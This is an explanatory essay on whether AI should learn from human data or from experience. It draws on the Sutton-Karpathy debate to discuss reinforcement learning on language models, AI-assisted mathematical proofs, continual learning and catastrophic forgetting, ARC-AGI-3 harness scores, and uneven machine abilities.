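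Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September it named six cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. He led the search for the learning rules Disco57 and Disco103. These rules would be natural tools for a company that wants to give its agents a good way of learning but no human knowledge.

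The company is less than a year old and, as Constantin (2026) noted in September in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, has no product. Its public announcements so far have been about money, staff and computing power, so there are no results yet by which to judge the method.

According to Constantin, the agents will act inside simulated worlds. An agent that worked out the laws of physics in such a world would discover the laws its engineers had programmed, unless it could also experiment on real materials. Sutton's big world hypothesis, as Sequoia Capital summarises it, applies to simulators as well as to agents, so he and Silver now seem to disagree about where an agent's experience should come from.

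Huang and Lin hope the system will rediscover language, but if agents invented a language among themselves, nothing would lead them to English, just as nothing led DORA to human alliances in Diplomacy. The agents would still have to learn our language from people before they could work with us. This matters less for discoveries that don't depend on convention, such as a new proof or a better battery, which are equally good whoever finds them. Silver's approach has its best chance with these, provided that the agents can check their ideas easily enough to learn from their mistakes.

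## What does reinforcement learning add to a model built from human text?

Unlike Silver, who has given up human data, most frontier laboratories pretrain a network on human text and then train it with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, these models are already partly the kind of learner that Sutton wants. If it only makes them more reliable at what they learned from people, "ghost" still describes them well.

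### How the reward stage works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an unusually simple version of reinforcement learning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates selected answers. They suspected, in line with Sutton's view, that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They then trained the base model with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

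In each round the model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics or programming. It writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly by chance. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer, but nothing checks the reasoning itself.

The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an "advantage":

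A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

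During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts to answer questions (10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 attempts). Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with one attempt per problem. When the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts, it scored 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor's score. The attempts also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

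But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, by alternating reinforcement learning with training on examples. The table compares R1-Zero with the finished R1 and with an early version of R1 that had learned from a few thousand conversational examples.

| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (per cent correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
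| Graduate-level science questions (per cent correct) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval, a test of how well a judge likes the replies (per cent) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The examples helped most with writing replies that people like. On the science questions, the model that had seen no examples of reasoning after pretraining stayed ahead. Guo and colleagues attribute the early dip in mathematics to the small number of examples, so the dip does not show that human examples are harmful in general. They also conclude that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, which is closer to Karpathy's view than to Sutton's.

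### Why the human start matters

A network with random weights would have learned nothing from this procedure, because it would almost never write a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 Base already solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems. If every problem had that chance of success, 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one correct answer.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt in a group fails, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The attempts then have no effect on the weights, apart from the penalty for drifting. About 15 per cent of groups contain a correct attempt when the success rate is 1 per cent, but only about one group in 60,000 does when the rate is one in a million. This is the cold start problem again, and *Reward Modeling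 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal proof by Davis and Recht that methods in this family cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

Even when some attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail reward carries little information. If the chance of success is p, the average information in one result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

As with the result of a game, this is 1 bit at even odds, about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 per cent, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million.

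R1-Zero's attempts could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in training up to twice that. Karpathy told Patel that learning from such attempts is like "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work produces one number, which training then applies to everything the model wrote. In pretraining, every token provides a correction. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

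Over the whole of R1-Zero's training, 5.3 million attempts at 1 bit each could have supplied at most about 0.7 megabytes of information about which answers were correct. That is hardly enough to teach a network mathematics from scratch, but it could be plenty for selecting among things the network can already do. Similarly, 20 bits are enough to pick one book out of a million, however long the books are.

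Sutton's agent would get most of its information from sensation, not reward. "We learn from all the data," he told Patel. R1-Zero learned very little this way. If one of its programs failed a test, the reward was lower, but the model did not learn to predict what the program would do. Karpathy's straw comparison is therefore a good criticism of how laboratories were applying reinforcement learning to language models, but a weaker criticism of Sutton's agent. A model also learns from all its data during pretraining, but that data comes from people.

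Patel also passed on a question from Ord, who wondered whether DeepMind had to train MuZero separately for each game because of limited information. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. R1-Zero learned mathematics, programming and logic in a single run, but it started from a network that already had some ability in each.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

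In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University challenged the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models before and after this training using pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

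The choice of k can reverse the result, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, problem A | 5% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve one problem that the base model could. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts at each problem, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also gave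 high probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote, and some of their own solutions already included the kind of reflection that had seemed new in R1-Zero.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the model's score at every k. So imitation, unlike trial and error, added ability in this comparison. This supports Karpathy only in part, because the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which had acquired much of its own skill through reinforcement learning.

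A base model might also get some answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. They examined 25 such problems that the base model had answered correctly in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program must pass every test.

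Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless argued that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k up to 1,024 on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

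Another language model judged the reasoning, because there was too much for people to read. The researchers ran this model several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But it had been trained on R1's solutions, so it may have favoured reasoning written in R1's style.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose one attempt in five uses sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which gives it 10 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.26, so sound attempts have an average advantage of about +1.5 and unsound ones about −0.4. This partly answers Karpathy's complaint that a successful attempt also strengthens its wrong turns. He is right about any single attempt, but over many attempts most wrong turns should appear more often in failures.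 The argument depends on sound reasoning succeeding more often, which Wen and colleagues accept will not always be the case. In their training run, many correct answers to easy questions still rested on flawed reasoning.

ProRL, a project at Nvidia, gave a different reply to Yue and colleagues, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and focused on subjects, such as mathematics, that base models already knew well. It trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, with adjustments to keep it exploring, and reported that the model's abilities had expanded.

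*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, examined ProRL's models question by question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model had failed in up to thousands of attempts, but failed 175 that the starting model could solve. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, as ProRL's argument would predict. On a hard graph-colouring task, which requires giving connected points different colours, the first version raised the success rate for a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent. With 2,048 attempts, both this version and the starting model solved every question.

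*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes either extreme harder to defend. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed in 256 attempts. As training continues, though, the model loses the ability to solve other problems, which increasingly cancels out these gains. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it. The losses therefore seem to come partly from training on problems the model can already solve.

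Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining trial and error with a little imitation. They found problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts, and gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them. They then applied reinforcement learning and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the tests were all in mathematics. Still, the result resembles the case of the bumblebees that needed a demonstrator to open the puzzle box, because a few examples made the reward reachable and the learner could then improve through practice.

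Part of the dispute is about what should count as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so any base model could solve any problem with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise this and test only realistic numbers of attempts. But whether an ability counts as absent or just unreliable then depends on how many attempts are allowed. By the standard of pass@k with a large enough k, a network that imitated people could already play AlphaGo's 1-in-10,000 move against Lee Sedol, yet few would conclude that AlphaGo's later training added nothing.

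Making simple skills more reliable can also give a model abilities that are new in practice. If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the proof 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, supported by theory and experiments, that reinforcement learning builds complex solutions out of simpler skills the model already has.

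There is less evidence that reinforcement learning changes how a model represents a problem internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed the probabilities of a model's final outputs but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors. That fits the view that training on human text supplies most of the model's understanding, though arithmetic errors are a narrow test of it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that a higher reward and a wider range of abilities are related but different, and that the limits depend on the base model, the task and the length of training.

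### Have hybrids gone beyond human knowledge?

Silver and Sutton wrote that imitating people by itself "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. Mathematics is the best place to test whether adding reinforcement learning overcomes that limit, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has seen before.

Their own example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. After learning from a hundred thousand human proofs, AlphaProof searched for new proofs, much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and learned from those that Lean accepted. It generated about a thousand proofs for every human one.

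At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A second program solved the geometry problem, and the two programs together scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

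AlphaProof is better evidence for Silver and Sutton's view than R1-Zero is. It generated nearly all the proofs it learned from, and Lean's feedback could not simply pass on human mistakes. But people supplied problems as well as the first hundred thousand proofs. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, so AlphaProof practised on questions that people had thought worth asking. Olympiad problems also have known solutions, so a medal shows great skill but not new knowledge.

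Open problems are a better test, if they really are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about. This was a useful literature search, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

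A stronger case followed in January 2026 with number 728 on Bloom's list, an Erdős problem about factorials. GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and another AI system, Aristotle, turned it into a proof that Lean accepted. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. Mathematicians found no earlier proof, but they found similar results that people had proved by similar methods.

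This result counts against a strict reading of "replica", since no document contained the proof. Karpathy's side can still credit most of the result to human text, because the methods were in the literature and a model trained on that text was well placed to recombine them. Sutton's side can point out that the proof became knowledge only when something other than a language model checked it. Sutton accepted in June 2026 that systems with such a check can make true discoveries.

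On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even when there is one, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript and that nobody has proved it before. Until other mathematicians have done this, the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much is new.

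If many of the results hold up, they will be hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that imitating people is the wrong place to start. They would not contradict his paper with Silver, which said only that imitation would not be enough by itself. Karpathy also expected the reward stage to matter, and told Patel that it can lead a model to solutions a person might never come up with. Sutton and Karpathy can therefore both cite the same theorem as support. Dividing the credit between the two stages makes little sense because each depends on the other. R1-Zero learned from correct attempts it could not have made without human text, and its base model would still fail five AIME problems in six without rewards.

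A system that reached the same level in mathematics without any human text would be much better evidence for Sutton's view, but none has done so yet. Until one does, it is more informative to ask how much hybrids still need from people as they improve. Guo and colleagues think better reasoning depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, with little need for human solutions. People still choose most of the questions, though AlphaProof generated some of its own during the Olympiad. When it could not solve a problem, it generated variations of it, trained on the ones it could prove, and tried the original again.

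## Can a language model go on learning after it is deployed?

A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed, so its millionth conversation starts from the same network as its first. AlphaProof was unusual in that its weights changed while it worked on an Olympiad problem. Patel remarked to Sutton that AI systems can solve difficult mathematics problems, which almost no animal can do, but lack the ability to keep learning that all mammals have.

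Sutton argues that an unexpected event neither surprises a language model nor changes it. Patel answered that models do change within their context. His example was a model that writes out one approach to a problem, rejects it, and starts again. That model is reacting to its own reasoning, while Sutton was talking about events in the world. A better example is a coding agent that runs a program, gets an error message it did not predict, and rewrites the program. Sutton's claim is therefore wrong within a task, though the same agent could repeat the mistake on a later task.

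In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel restated Sutton's case as an argument about wasted computation. The bitter lesson favours methods that use computation well, but most of a language model's computation goes to running it for users, and the model learns nothing from it.

### Learning without changing the weights

Patel's answer depends on in-context learning, so it matters whether a network learns from its input or just recognises something it already knew. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford trained a small transformer from scratch on sequences of inputs and answers. Each sequence followed a new random linear rule, so the network could not memorise the answers. After training, it predicted the next answer about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such a rule.

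Later that year Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer could do this with attention, the operation it uses to draw on earlier tokens. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The network multiplies each value by how well its key matches the query, then adds up the results.

Suppose the rule is y = wx and the learner has to find w from examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). If it starts at w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to reduce its squared errors, it arrives at

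w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. Its prediction for a new input x is then

wx = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention layer computes the same sum if the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the answers yᵢ and the query is x. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for a rule that doubles its input. The network has in effect fitted w without changing any of its weights. When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with this simplified attention, the networks' behavior matched the formula almost exactly.

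Karpathy had work like this in mind when he told Patel that in-context learning may run a small loop of gradient descent inside the network's layers, though he added that nobody really knows. The sum above does not depend on the order of the examples, but Lingfeng Shen and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLaMA, a model trained on ordinary text, responded to the order of its examples differently from gradient descent. The small networks prove that attention can carry out a learning algorithm, but not that a commercial assistant uses this one.

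### Weights and working memory

Patel suggested to Karpathy that models seem most intelligent in context because they retain so much more about each token there than in their weights. He compared the 0.07 bits that Llama 3's weights can hold per training token with the space the same model uses for each token of a document it reads. Each of its 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value has 128 numbers. That makes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, this is 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits, which is about 35 million times what the weights can hold per training token (using the unrounded figure of 0.075 bits).

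Karpathy agreed and compared this store to a person's working memory. A model asked about a book will usually give a roughly correct answer from its weights, and a much better one if the user pastes in the relevant chapter.

But the ratio compares amounts of storage, so it doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times as much from a sentence in its context as from the same sentence in training. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The other 2.6 million bits mostly hold the results of calculations about that token and the text before it, for each layer to use. The figure of 0.07 bits is also an average, and a fact that appears on a million web pages takes up a much larger share of the weights than one that appears once.

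The comparison is more useful for showing how much storage working memory needs. A document of 128,000 tokens would take up about 42 gigabytes, nearly a third of the space the weights need, and at about 430,000 tokens the working memory would be larger than the weights. An agent that worked for years could not keep everything in this form, so it would have to discard most of its experience or convert it into something smaller.

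Mammals do convert recent experience into lasting memory, though part of that process can fail. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hold a conversation but formed almost no lasting memories of events, like the colleague with amnesia in Karpathy's comparison. Yet the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Each day he didn't remember having tried it, but practice was still changing his brain. A language model with frozen weights doesn't improve even in that way.

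### Why developers don't leave training switched on

Updating a model's weights during use would let it keep learning, but this tends to destroy what the network already knows. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, then taught it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because each weight contributes to many skills, so an update that improves one can damage others. Pretraining avoids the problem by mixing subjects throughout, but an agent at work might spend a month with one client and then a month with another, so its data would not be mixed in the same way.

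Forgetting is still severe in language models. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 71 per cent when they trained only a small add-on to the network, a common way to save computation. When they instead used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent.

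Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on examples, even when both produced the same skill at the new task. They argue that a model learning from its own attempts stays close to what it already does, whereas training on someone else's examples can change its behavior much more. This gives some support to Sutton's preference for trial and error, though the models had all first been trained on human text.

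A network can also lose its plasticity, or ability to learn new things, as Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell apart two categories at a time from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each pair, the network trained on 600 pictures of each category and was tested on 100 others, then moved on to the next pair with a fresh output layer. They didn't test it on earlier pairs, so forgetting those could not lower its score. Its accuracy still fell, from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

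In another experiment, a larger network started with five categories of picture and received five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on all the earlier pictures, so it should not have forgotten them. By the end, its earlier training had left it about five percentage points less accurate than a new network trained on all 100 categories at once.

Dohare and colleagues traced the decline partly to units that had stopped responding to any input and so could no longer learn. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random values. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks. The method resembles Sutton's idea of discovery as variation and selection. But the networks tested were far smaller than a language model, so the results are little guide to how soon a large model would lose its ability to learn.

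### Notes, temporary training and self-editing

Since changing the weights is risky, most developers store new knowledge outside them. An agent writes notes to a file, and the software around it puts the notes back into the context when the next task begins. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that combining a memory file with automatic removal of outdated material from the context improved agents' performance by 39 per cent on its own test of information search. Removing the outdated material alone improved performance by 29 per cent, so the file accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

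How much notes help a model depends on what it chooses to write. In 2025, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described an agent that scored 66.7 per cent with 18,282 tokens of notes. When the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, its score fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored without notes. The researchers got better results by having the model add and correct separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file. Even good notes are a poor way to store a skill like Molaison's mirror drawing, which people learn without being able to describe it.

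Another approach, test-time training, changes the model's weights for a single problem and discards the changes after answering. It did well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A program can hide one pair, train the model to predict it from the others, and make more examples by rotating and recolouring the grids. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the method brought the best score in a 2024 competition to 53.5 per cent. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry of 2025 combined it with artificial training puzzles and scored 24 per cent, using a model with only 4 billion weights.

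Frontier models have since far exceeded those scores by reasoning at length. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This shows that reasoning in context can also solve these tasks. It doesn't show that test-time training is the weaker method, because Claude Opus 5 is presumably far larger than the competition entries.

Test-time training could also replace part of the working memory. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues described a model with 3 billion weights that keeps training on a document while processing it. The model benefited from longer documents about as much as an ordinary transformer, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at retrieving one specific detail from a long text. One would expect this from Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy recollection.

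Patel proposed in October 2025 that a model might treat fine-tuning as a tool and decide when to use it. He said he was agnostic about whether this would work, and that researchers had told him the most naive version, training on everything the model observes, did not work very well. Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had already built something similar in June. Their system, SEAL, has a model read a passage, write a list of facts that follow from it, and train on the list. Reinforcement learning rewards lists that lead to better answers. On questions about a passage the model could no longer see, its score rose from 33 to 47 per cent, slightly higher than when GPT-4.1 wrote the lists. SEAL still suffered from catastrophic forgetting, since the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

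In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a more thorough redesign called nested learning, which treats a network as many learning processes running at different speeds. In their design, Hope, some parts change often as the model reads and others change rarely, so new material doesn't have to overwrite old material. A version with 1.3 billion weights averaged about 57 per cent on a group of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52 per cent for a standard transformer. An earlier Google design, Titans, did almost as well as Hope. These tests measure what a model can do after training on ordinary text, not whether it can keep learning over a year on the job.

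### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best available test of whether a language model can learn from its own actions. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, it comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. Its small games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes select a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything resembling an existing game, so knowledge from human text should help very little. Apart from some easy opening levels, they also rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Because rewards are so rare, an agent has to learn mainly by seeing what its actions do, which is how Sutton thinks most learning happens.

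The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. For each level it completes, it earns roughly

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed and a is the number the agent used. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

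| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

An agent would get about the March score if it matched people on the first level of one game in 13 and completed nothing else. The foundation contrasted that score with people, who can solve 100 per cent of the games. That figure means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the table.

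The early scores may also have understated how well models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment with five text games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, although its preview version had scored 0.40 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-3 set in March. The text versions may have been easier because they could not reproduce all the spatial logic, but the model could evidently discover rules by acting when the games were in a familiar form.

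### Where does the learning happen?

The two September scores come from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each frame of the game to the model, sends its chosen action back, and controls how much of the game's history the model can see. OpenAI investigated the official harness in July after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. It found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and the brief notes in its replies. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each.

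OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and, instead of deleting older material, summarised it and continued from the summary, a method called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings available to every customer fair, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

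He had good reason to distrust the second kind. In the foundation's own trials, a harness designed at Duke University around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. In such a case, people have supplied part of the solution. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, say that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with their harness. This is the vendor's own figure, and it probably refers to the easier public set, since ARC Prize does not share its private games.

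ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
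| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from a better record of the game. ARC Prize did not test preserved reasoning and the better record separately.

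Neither harness changed Astra's weights. Everything Astra learned about a game was in its context, and the gap between the scores shows how much it lost when it had to rely on its own notes. The adapter contained no strategy for the games, so it would be misleading to credit the harness with the learning, or to treat 99.9 per cent as a property of the network alone. A person who lost most of their memory of a game every few minutes would also play badly, and their results would not measure how well they learn.

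Astra's play is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's criticism. In the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. In a test with a third harness, where Astra could write and run code, it built a small simulator for a maze game with moving guards and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra began by imitating text, but here it built a transition model and corrected it from experience.

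The games have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way. ARC Prize says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world and that Astra's score does not prove general intelligence. Developers have also had since March to train on similar games. ARC Prize found signs of such training with its earlier puzzles, when Gemini 3 used their standard colour code without being told it. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which reduces the risk that such training raised the score but does not remove it.

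The test's main limitation for Sutton's argument is that the learning only has to last for one game. People finish most of the games in a few minutes, and an agent is scored on its first encounter with each, so it can forget everything before the next. That suits a system with a large working memory and frozen weights, but a job in Sutton's big world would go on for years. A harder version of the test would have an agent play all 55 games in order, then compare its play on the last few with that of a fresh copy. Both copies of Astra would have the same weights, so the experienced one could do better only if its notes from the earlier games helped.

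## Will machine abilities stay uneven and unlike those of animals?

A model that works out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person may still give foolish advice about an errand. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy explains this unevenness by contrasting models with animals, which must handle many tasks at once, some of them created by rivals, and die if they fail at any of them. Language models improve where human text is plentiful and where training can reward a correct answer. People go on using a model even if it can't count the letters in "strawberry".

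Natural selection favours animals that do well on average in the situations their ancestors met, and it can leave large gaps in their abilities elsewhere. Reed warblers, for example, often hatch a cuckoo's egg and feed the chick, even though it throws out their own eggs and grows to several times their size. The warblers lose their whole brood, but the behaviour persists, partly because most warbler nests never contain a cuckoo.

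Human abilities are uneven too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from December 2025, points out that humans are good at reading faces and handling objects but bad at probability and slow at arithmetic. Human ability looks even to us partly because we choose the tasks, and we judge language models by what people find easy. A person would look just as uneven as a language model if judged by what is easy for a computer.

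### Checkable answers and the laboratories' priorities

At Sequoia Capital's conference in April 2026, Karpathy explained jaggedness by two conditions: a task has to be "verifiable", and "labs care" about it. The model-written summary on his blog turns this into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula can't be literally true. It implies that a model has no special ability at a task if any factor is zero, but models write good letters, which no program can check. Economic value is also probably a reason for training attention, so the formula may count it twice.

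Karpathy needs the second condition to explain his own examples. One line of code can check how many r's are in a word, so a lack of verifiability doesn't explain why models got it wrong. Laboratories had little reason to train for it. But the second condition makes his account harder to test. Whenever a model fails at a checkable task, one can say that the laboratories didn't care enough about it, and outsiders can rarely find out whether that's true because laboratories seldom publish their training tasks. Karpathy calls the pattern a "big mystery" in the transcript from Sequoia Capital.

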